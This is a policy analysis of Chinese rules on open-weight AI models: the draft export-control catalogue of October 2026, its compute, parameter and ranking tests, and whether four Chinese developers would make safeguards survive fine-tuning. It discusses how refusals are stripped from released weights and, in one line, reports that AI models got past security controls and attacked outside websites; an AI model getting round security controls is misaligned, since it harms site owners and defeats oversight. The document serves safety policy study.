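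Moonshot's case is mixed evidence. It shows that a company with a filed chatbot can find hacking material in its own data and remove it. But Moonshot gave cyber capability, not content security, as its motive, and a content filter could not have done part of the work. The standard's sampling rules deal with items such as texts and images, while Moonshot also had to work out which of its simulated training tasks taught the model to break into systems.

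## Chinese government controls on releasing weights

The Interim Measures regulate services but do not cover uploading model weights. China's export controls apply to technology that leaves the country, whether or not it is used to offer a service, and in 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed extending them to AI models. Under its October draft, publishing the weights of the largest Chinese models would count as an export, but running the same models for foreign customers from servers in China would not.

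### The Commerce Ministry's meetings

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the ministry had met Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a Transpacifica commentary by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster, quotes the report's main passages. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. According to Cheung and Wang, officials also suggested making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology.

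According to Webster, "limits" on an open model could mean two things, since nobody can restrict a model on someone else's server after its release. A company could train the model to do less before publishing it, or keep the strongest version closed, as Alibaba had already done, apparently for business reasons. He suggested watching for laboratories that stopped publishing their best models, and for open weights with government-required restrictions. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all published strong models since then. Moonshot did cut some hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but presented this as its own decision.

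The meetings were probably part of the preparation for the October draft. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, later said that government departments had worked on the revision since the first half of the year and had consulted research institutions and companies.

### Announcement 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The government has often used the catalogue to protect industries in which China leads. The July 2025 revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration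 threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the export catalogue. It has 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI items and restrict the export of the other 17. Besides models, the AI items include chip designs, computing clusters, voiceprint recognition and the detection of AI-generated content. The consultation closed on 15 November. The proposed bans and licences take effect only when the ministries issue the final catalogue, but a temporary duty to register exports began immediately.

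Two of the items depend on the training data. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, could not leave the country. A model trained on "important data", which the CAC defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, would need a licence. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains that the control would apply even if the data itself stayed in China.

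The licence requirement has an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, the data must not have substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in its field, and the model must not reproduce the data in its output. This last condition is unusual in the draft because it concerns how a model behaves. It would be hard to guarantee for published weights, because anyone who has them can try many ways to extract memorised text without an external filter to stop them.

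### Three tests for large models

The ministries would also require a licence to export the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests. Core technology means the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods of making training or use more efficient. An open-weight release discloses only some of this. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, developers who publish weights generally keep their training data and code private.

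One test is whether training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, used the same number. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

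A second test is size, with a threshold of two trillion parameters. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 met it when the draft appeared, but no model from DeepSeek or Zhipu did. The two numbers can give very different results because large Chinese models usually have a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the network for each token. By a common rule of thumb,

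training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

By this formula, a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active at a time, would need roughly 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If all its parameters were active, about six trillion tokens would be enough. The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows the main run, but it shows why a rule based on computing alone would miss most of the strongest Chinese models.

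Parameter counts are easy to game, however, and ChinaTalk expects that some developers might design models with just under two trillion parameters. Alibaba, by contrast, announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

A model of any size would also need a licence if its capability were at a "global leading" level, which a note in the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten. The ranking can come from any mainstream testing organisation or large industrial platform, and can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other measures. The ministries do not name a ranking, and rankings often disagree. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash topped a weekly usage ranking in October, so it might need a licence on that basis. A model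 could also need one because it ranked among the ten safest. The criterion is therefore better suited to identifying technology that a government might be proud of than to identifying dangerous models.

Accounts of the proposal differ on whether a model must meet more than one test to be covered. The Straits Times describes it as covering models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats the data test and the three capability tests as separate, so that meeting any one is enough. ChinaTalk also applies the capability tests without reference to data. The law firm's reading is more reliable because its lawyers work through the draft's annex item by item. Under that reading, the proposal would cover far more models.

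### AI tools for cyberattack

Under the proposal, the ministries would prohibit the export of technology for AI-assisted network attacks and for generating and mutating malicious code, which means rewriting it so that security software no longer recognises it. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the conditions attached to these bans refer to highly sensitive targets, namely critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do, would require an export licence if it met the stated technical conditions.

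In answers to reporters that IT之家 reprinted in full, the ministry justified the controls by saying that such tools could attack those systems or get around national defences. It added that the tools could threaten the security of China and of humanity if non-state actors or malicious groups obtained them. None of the content-security rules is as explicit about deliberate misuse by people outside China.

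The practical effect depends on whether officials treat a general model as an attack tool. GLM-5.3 is a programming model, yet it helped Zhipu and its partners find more than two thousand vulnerabilities in open-source software. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a system's technical indicators, actual functions and intended use, not its name. By those criteria GLM-5.3 is ambiguous, because it can find flaws but seems intended as an assistant for programmers. Officials will probably not count general models as attack tools, because doing so would require a hacking review for almost every strong coding model, and the ministry has promised that most AI technology can still leave China freely.

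On the narrow reading, a company couldn't publish a model built specifically to write malware for attacks on power grids. It could still publish a general model that writes malware when a user asks, subject to the three tests for large models. The ministries also propose to exempt technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the controls wouldn't cover an attack program that its makers had already posted online.

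### Hosted services and open releases

For large models that need a licence, the ministry's answers distinguish between the ways a model can reach foreign users, based mainly on whether controlled technology moves from China to another country. A foreign user who sends questions to a server in China receives the model's answers but not its weights.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
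|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights supplied to a foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| New weights released as open source | An export, with an automatic licence |
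| Weights or papers already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for hosted services favours the form of access in which the developer can keep logs, run filters and close accounts, although an attacker can still do plenty of damage through an API. However, the developer doesn't have to take any of these measures to qualify. A company whose hosted model readily helped a foreign hacker would be just as exempt from export controls as one with strict safeguards.

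The ministry has not defined what counts as a lightweight on-device version. It could be a compressed copy of a large model or a small model trained on the large model's answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies against relying on a label such as "on-device model", since the final rules may depend on what a company actually provides. A broad definition would let companies distribute quite capable weights without a licence.

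Open releases would get "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", and the ministry says these exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reported them. This would make it easier to publish weights to the entire world than to supply them to one foreign company. That fits an industrial policy that depends on open models. A regulator worried mainly about misuse would make open release the harder option, since officials can vet a named customer but not everyone who visits Hugging Face.

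Cheung and Wang describe that policy. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. Open releases let outside developers improve Chinese models, encourage Chinese chipmakers to adapt their hardware to them, and spread Chinese technical standards. Chinese government offices, banks and the armed forces can run open models offline on classified data without fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. The ministry promises even easier treatment for exports to other members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July.

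Automatic licensing could still give the government some control, because a company would have to report a release and officials could slow or question an application even if they normally approved it on receipt. The easier licensing also seems to cover only restricted technology. Prohibited exports cannot be licensed, so a developer that trained a model on core data would have no lawful way to publish it.

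The exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to publish weights before the catalogue is final, because the final version would presumably not cover weights that had already been uploaded. ChinaTalk expects developers to rush out models above the thresholds. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights while the consultation was still open, but it had followed almost the same schedule for K3 in July, so the timing is only weak evidence that it hurried.

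### Interim registration

The registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and runs until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must register on the Ministry of Commerce's online platform. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

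Four events trigger registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing domestic technology for use abroad, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal take to include licensing model weights
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands
- any other situation that the ministry specifies

ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. The registration rule, and later a licence requirement, would give the ministry a more direct way to stop a similar sale.

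Open release is not listed by name, but an open licence permits use abroad, and companies have acted as though open release counts as an export. The ministry's form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a corporate group. The other fields ChinaTalk describes cover the recipient, the technology code, the user and purpose, and the level of secrecy. None of them concerns refusals, dangerous capabilities or the effects of fine-tuning. The user and purpose fields also fit poorly with a file that anyone can download anonymously.

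State media reported the first registrations within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, had completed registration and the steps for open release and overseas licensing. Some English reports, including The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), called this approval. The post refers to registration, both in the translation quoted by The Business Times and in the Chinese wording reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Approval implies that officials judged the models fit for release, whereas registration gives the ministry information.

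MiniMax told Reuters that its registration covered the open release and overseas licensing of some recently released and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Officials can hardly have examined all of those models in depth in under a week, especially any that were still unfinished. Some companies may have talked to the ministry beforehand, since it says it heard the views of major firms while preparing the draft. But the published procedure includes nothing like the testing that a chatbot undergoes during filing in China.

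ChinaTalk considers the registration system as important as the list itself. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with one. The government should be able to use it to learn who exports what before deciding which exports need a licence. Officials could also use it to find out how many open releases would meet the proposed thresholds, and then tighten or relax the rules.

### Protecting technology or preventing misuse

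The ministry says the AI items guard against loss of control and misuse, and also describes them as routine management of the technology trade. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models, chip designs and computing clusters appear to be mainly about intellectual property, while those on cyber capabilities and training data appear to be mainly about state security. Chinese leaders may not see much difference between the two aims, as Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

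The two purposes lead to different rules, however. The ministry says it will promptly remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This is sensible for protecting a lead, because a competitor gains little from an obsolete method. But a model that can break into a small company's network is just as dangerous after better models appear, unless companies improve their defences. Under the top-ten test, a model would likewise drop out of the category when ten others overtook it, although its weights hadn't changed.

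There is a reasonable argument for judging a model's danger relative to other available models, because controlling a model achieves little if attackers can already download a stronger one. But that argument supports comparing it only with models whose weights are public, and the proposed rankings also include closed models. The most dangerous downloadable model in the world could therefore rank eleventh, behind closed American systems.

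If the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, a developer could comply without changing a model's safety training. It would need to keep records of its training data, reliably estimate the computing it used and monitor the rankings. It would not have to train the model to refuse anything, remove a dangerous ability or test what happens after fine-tuning. Only the data items give developers an incentive to leave knowledge out, and their purpose is to protect state secrets and other sensitive Chinese information. A manual for attacking a power station's control software might count as important data, but a foreign paper on making a virus spread more easily probably would not. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public is exempt.

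Under the biomedical part of the draft, the ministries would prohibit the export of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, including growing them repeatedly to give them new abilities, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The exemptions for drug platforms and products do not apply to these techniques. Because this item covers laboratory techniques, a general language model that explained one to a foreign user would presumably still fall under the draft's AI category, and descriptions of the draft mention no biological test for that category.

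### Guidance on weapons knowledge

Chinese regulators have addressed weapons knowledge in non-binding guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by cybersecurity bodies in September 2025, includes the risk that extremists could use AI to learn how to make missiles or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The first edition, from 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. The framework also notes that flaws in a foundation model can pass into models built on it, a problem that open release makes harder to correct.

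Developers who followed that advice would have to leave a capability out of the weights, the kind of safeguard that withstood tampering best in *Deep Ignorance*. But the framework does not list subjects to exclude, limit how much dangerous material may remain, or set a test for the finished model, so a company that excluded a few manuals on nerve agents could claim to have followed the advice. Making the advice a requirement would need something like the national standard's sampling rules, with much lower limits.

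### Proposals for tiered controls

Several Chinese legal scholars want the government to regulate open models according to their risk. Cheung and Wang name Zhang Huibin, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan among them and think Beijing is converging on this approach. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with the authorities. Strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed or be opened only within a strictly controlled scope.

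The October draft resembles Chen's scheme in outline. Most AI technology could still be exported freely, the largest and highest-ranked models would need a licence, and models trained on core data could not be exported. The main difference is that Chen wants a security assessment before a frontier model is released, whereas the ministries propose an automatic licence. If they adopted his version, the effect on the weights would depend on what the assessment measured. An assessment modelled on filing would mostly test whether a model refuses to produce forbidden content, and anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. One modelled on the tests that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 would measure hacking ability, and a developer might have to train a model differently to pass, or else withhold it.

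Huang Li goes further, in research supported by a major grant from the National Social Science Fund. According to Cheung and Wang's summary, Huang proposes that the government keep a negative list of models whose weights developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

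Huang's test concerns what other people could do with the weights, so a developer could not pass it by adding refusals. An assessor would need to remove the refusals, then measure what the model could do. A thorough assessor would also have to fine-tune the model on relevant material, because an attacker could do the same. Huang's proposal comes closest to requiring tamper testing among the proposals for Chinese rules, though Cheung and Wang do not report that Huang asks for such tests by name.

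The weapons part of the list is workable in principle, at least for biology, where *Deep Ignorance* provides both a filter and a rough test. The vulnerability part, as summarised, is much harder to apply. Any model that reads code well will find some flaws, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro find many, so a literal reading would bar most of the open-weight models Chinese companies now publish. Officials would have to decide what level of hacking ability is too dangerous to release, and whether to raise that level as other countries' models improve.

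## Whether the four developers would adopt tamper resistance

No Chinese rule in force requires developers to make safeguards survive modification, nor would the October draft of the export catalogue. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu would need their own reasons to do so. Casper and colleagues found nothing about training against tampering in the documentation for R1, Qwen3 or GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek's report on V4 and Moonshot's release post for Kimi K3 don't mention it either.

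### What it would cost

How much useful ability a model loses depends on which subject the developer filters out of its training data. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, models trained without hazardous biology did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reading, so a company that mainly sells a programming assistant would lose little by filtering biology. Biology still has some commercial value to these developers. Alibaba names the drug company AstraZeneca as a client, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and Moonshot advertises K3.1 Pro's score on a biology benchmark. Filtering out hacking would remove more useful ability because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which many foreign customers want. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

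If cost were the only consideration, a developer would filter biology first. Moonshot and Tencent started with hacking instead, probably because AI-assisted intrusions were already in the news and governments were asking about them.

Computing power is scarce in China. Cheung and Wang put AI spending by the four largest American technology companies at $350 billion or more in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. They also cite DeepSeek's founder as saying that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu each concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba can afford a range of models. None of the smaller three is likely to repeat a main training run for safety. But filtering the training data before a run that the company has already planned adds less than 1% to the computing bill, so the developers would mainly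 have to wait for their next new model.

Testing for tamper resistance is cheaper still. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. By the rule of thumb for training operations, the same attack on K3.1 Pro would need about

6 × 104 billion active parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 100,000 times as many as one such attack. Moonshot could run a hundred of these attacks with a thousandth of the computing in a run of that size. An attack that used reinforcement learning would need more, but Moonshot already has the machines, and it trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the hacking cuts just for comparison. The computing required doesn't explain why no Chinese developer has published a tampering test.

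Customers who want to modify the models are a more serious obstacle. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of closed models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, but the committees did not calculate what it costs a company to run downloaded weights itself.

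A safeguard that made all fine-tuning harder would remove part of the reason these companies chose the models. Methods like TAR, which made a model's writing less fluent, are a poor fit for this market. Filtering the training data conflicts much less with customers' needs. Airbnb could still fine-tune a filtered Qwen model to handle guests' complaints. Only customers who needed the filtered subject, such as security firms, would have to add data on it themselves or choose another model.

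Foreign customers also have a reason to want political refusals to stay easy to remove. Perplexity, for example, would have had less use for an R1 that resisted retraining. A developer that wants approval at home and sales abroad would do best if customers could remove its political refusals but not its misuse safeguards. Filtering out dangerous knowledge comes close to this because it doesn't make the political refusals any harder to remove.

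### What it would earn

These companies would probably value permission to publish more than any other reward, and the government doesn't currently require misuse safeguards for it. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their export registration within a week of the October draft. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state media account named neither the model versions nor the destination countries, and that registration in China doesn't amount to approval by any other government. A company that can register without durable safeguards gains nothing with officials by adding them.

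That may change. Ding and Anderson report that in early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said the country intended to build security measures into AI development, and that the commission said it was speeding up new safety standards. Meinhardt and colleagues think a major incident could lead the government to restrict open-weight development quickly. A developer with tested safeguards could then show them to officials, but it is hard to say how much this would help, since officials might restrict everyone after a bad enough incident.

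Foreign trust is a weaker incentive to adopt tamper resistance than it first appears. Li Zixuan, the Zhipu product director who said that Americans do not accept a Chinese company's API, also said Zhipu had learned from R1's success that open release makes a company famous, and that some of the attention later turns into paid API use and partnerships. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said in the interview that Cheung and Wang cite. On this account, Zhipu wins users by releasing the weights, because they can then avoid sending data to a Chinese server whether or not the model has safeguards.

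American users' descriptions of their own precautions support this reading. Airbnb told CNBC that it ran its few Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States, as Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports. DoorDash treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, and checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether anyone has changed them. These measures protect DoorDash from the model but don't prevent a stranger from turning the same weights into a hacking tool, and DoorDash has little reason to pay a developer to prevent that.

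Protection against foreign bans would be a stronger reason to adopt tamper resistance if the American complaints were mainly about misuse. The measures under discussion are serious enough to worry a Chinese developer. Since 2025, officials have explored options including putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list and imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host their models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury Department and the White House science office have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The two House committees went further and recommended banning the models from federal systems and removing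 them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

But tamper resistance would not address most of the complaints. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees object to American dependence on Chinese technology and accuse Chinese developers of distillation, in this case training on the outputs of American models without permission. Officials have also considered a campaign about possible backdoors. Tamper resistance would address the concerns of Andrew Garbarino, who chairs one of the committees and was alarmed by reports that a Chinese open-weight model had matched leading American systems at finding vulnerabilities, and Andy Ogles, who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee and complained of "stripped-out safety guardrails". Yet a ban by country of origin would cover Chinese models regardless of their safeguards. The Department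 of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, so DeepSeek has less access left to protect there.

Liability for American hosts would create a better incentive than a ban, because a cloud company that could be sued over a model's behaviour would prefer one with documented safeguards and might begin asking for test results. The administration has not imposed any of these restrictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with constitutional protections for speech.

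Reputation among researchers matters to the companies. Meinhardt and colleagues describe open release as a way for laboratory staff to gain credibility in the global AI community. But publishing safety results can hurt a company's reputation, since any critic can quote poor figures such as DeepSeek's for R1's unfiltered weights. A company that published a tampering test would probably have to report that its safeguards failed.

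### Where the harm falls

DeepSeek has to deal with the regulator if its app produces a forbidden answer in China. But if someone uses a copy of its weights to break into a foreign ministry, DeepSeek bears little of the damage and isn't responsible for the intrusion under the content-security rules.

The senior Zhipu engineer who told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little was speaking only of threats to China. The engineer added that the United States, the only country with enough computing power to pose such a threat, already has stronger models. This was a fair argument about Chinese national security in July 2026, but it leaves out harm to everyone else.

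Later events also weakened the argument. The engineer spoke on 17 July, four weeks before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3's unexpected gains in hacking. Chinese organisations presumably run some of the open-source software in which Zhipu's systems found flaws, and the Ministry of Commerce has since treated AI attack tools as a danger to China itself. The engineer's reasoning is weaker still for biology, because an engineered disease could reach China from anywhere.

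The Chinese government has mixed interests in hacking ability. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls. An official with that view would have a reason to withhold the strongest models' weights to keep them out of foreign hands, but not to make a model worse at hacking everywhere, including in China.

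### Did the draft export ban lead to the cuts in hacking ability?

Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive abilities after the government proposed banning exports of such technology. The order of events is correct, but the first of these models came out too soon after the proposal to have been a response to it. The ministries published their draft on 16 October and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. By then Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data and simulated tasks, trained the model and the comparison version, and tested both. No company could do all that in a week with a model of 2.8 trillion parameters.

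Moonshot had 14 weeks between launching K3 and launching K3.1 Pro, and several earlier events could have influenced it:

- In early July the Ministry of Commerce held its meetings about limiting advanced models. Reuters did not list Moonshot among the participants, but the ministry later said that it had consulted major firms.
- K3's release in July helped American officials who favoured restrictions to regain influence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation.
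- On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3's hacking ability.
- Over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites.
- In August Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 gave Moonshot a domestic example.

These dates fit private pressure from officials as well as they fit concern about foreign reactions, and the available evidence can't distinguish between the two. Moonshot's own explanation leans towards concern about foreign reactions. The company's announcement of its limit on hacking ability also argued that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That argument sounds like a defence of open release aimed at people who might restrict it.

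The draft would also be an odd reason for the cuts, because its ban on attack tools probably doesn't cover general programming models. Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, 19 days after the draft, which is also too soon for the draft to have changed the data for a model of that size. Alibaba launched its newest flagship on 16 November without uploading the weights. The draft could have affected that choice, since a company can make it in a day, but Alibaba had been making the same choice for more than a year. The draft is more likely to influence models that are in training now.

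### Alibaba's choice to withhold its strongest models

A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't need tamper resistance. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, dates Alibaba's shift toward closed models to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became its first major model without downloadable weights. In Transpacifica, Graham Webster dates Alibaba's first closed flagship to shortly before April 2026. He treats DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open releases around that time as a sign that Alibaba was following its own strategy, not a government order.

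Alibaba has a commercial motive to keep its models closed. It wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year, and it can charge for every request to a model that exists only on its own servers. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company between the technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about API income. The managers seem to have won, since Alibaba launched three closed models within three days that spring. More than 100 developers backed a request for the weights of its video model WAN 2.5, but Alibaba had not published them by April.

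Alibaba continued the pattern in November with Qwen4-Max. It withheld the weights but promised smaller versions soon, and it added security measures after a series of incidents had raised concern about open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Withholding weights began as a way to sell cloud services but now also looks like a safety measure. It does work as one, without reducing the model's ability or requiring new research.

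The others would find this harder to copy. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and rely on customers who run the models elsewhere. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly installed localised versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek could supply such clients without publishing the weights, but it would lose the foreign developers who made it famous. Zhipu has already tried keeping its flagship model closed and given that up.

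Withholding the flagships also leaves the smaller open models exposed, and those cost the least to retrain. Filtering also costs the least at that size. *Deep Ignorance* tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, and Alibaba publishes many smaller ones. Alibaba could therefore keep its flagships closed and train its small open models without hazardous biology data, though it has not said that it plans to.

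### How outsiders grade the four

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The index covers every one of the four developers except Moonshot. Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade, is included here for comparison.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
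|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it would do if it found them. Reviewers accused all three of "passive deference to regulation" and attributed their grades more to China's rules than to their own initiative. If the reviewers are right, the companies won't develop tamper resistance unprompted, but they might adopt it quickly if officials made it a condition of release.

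These grades are a rough guide. Developers score higher on some indicators for agreeing with the institute's outlook, such as by endorsing a statement on superintelligence. Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning is one indicator out of 37, so a developer that solved the problem would barely change its overall grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro. The low marks aren't peculiar to China, since xAI and Mistral also failed. The seven-member panel included the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing.

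Zhipu's record shows that a developer's promise may say little about what it will do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, credited the company with saying it was developing a plan for existential risk. Seven months later the institute found no published framework, and Zhipu's grade had fallen from D to D-. Zhipu was still the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey.

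The research firm SemiAnalysis counted published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including all four developers, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a result that a reader could match to the particular model, and nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases.

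SemiAnalysis counted a model only if it had a figure or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not extend a flagship's result to its smaller versions, which lowers the share for a company like Alibaba that releases many sizes. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures as a safety ranking and said that a missing result doesn't prove that no test was done. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk, but outsiders can't check these claims without results.

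### The four compared

Optimists can point to a quick change in 2026, when Zhipu delayed a release for safety reasons, Moonshot removed profitable training material, and Tencent did something similar with Hy4, all within about three months and without a rule that required it. The results so far favour the sceptics. Anthropic reportedly found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3 even after the cuts, and neither Zhipu nor Moonshot has said what happens to its safeguards under fine-tuning. Even Xiaojian Li, who favours such cuts to training material, told Ding and Anderson that no existing method can completely eliminate a model's risk. The companies have shown that they respond to pressure, but mostly with measures that delay a release by no more than a few weeks.

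| Developer | Done | Said or promised | Not disclosed | What could change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published R1's results with and without its external filter | Signed the 2024 commitments; says it tests and attacks its own models | Safety results for V4; any filter for dangerous knowledge | A condition on export licences; demands from Chinese government clients |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Withheld its strongest models; released Qwen3Guard | Signed the 2024 commitments; promises smaller open Qwen4 models | What it changed to reduce hacking ability; how its small models respond to tampering | Rules or liability that cover small open models |
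| Moonshot (Kimi) | Cut some hacking material from K3.1 Pro and published the effect | Aims not to push the frontier of hacking ability with open weights | Whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability; any filter for biology | A new main training run; independent tampering tests |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights for evaluation; reported software flaws | Signed the 2024 commitments; said it was preparing a plan for existential risk | What the evaluation measured; a safety framework | Liability for foreign hosts; customers who ask for test results |

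DeepSeek seems the least likely of the four to adopt tamper resistance on its own. It has a strong reputation for openness, Chinese officials have let it publish as before, and the American government market is already closed to it. Hackers' use of its models has brought bad publicity but no reported penalty. A licence condition from Beijing would probably affect DeepSeek more than anything foreigners do.

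Of the four developers, Alibaba is the best able to pay for durable safeguards, but it has the least need of them for its flagships. The unmet need is in its smaller models, and Alibaba would add safeguards there only if a regulator or a large cloud customer cared about those models specifically.

Zhipu depends more than Alibaba on foreign users who run its weights, so it has more to lose if American hosts become liable for Chinese models. It has also shown that it will delay releasing a finished model. A tampering test needs so little computing that it would fit into a two-week delay like the one before GLM-5.3.

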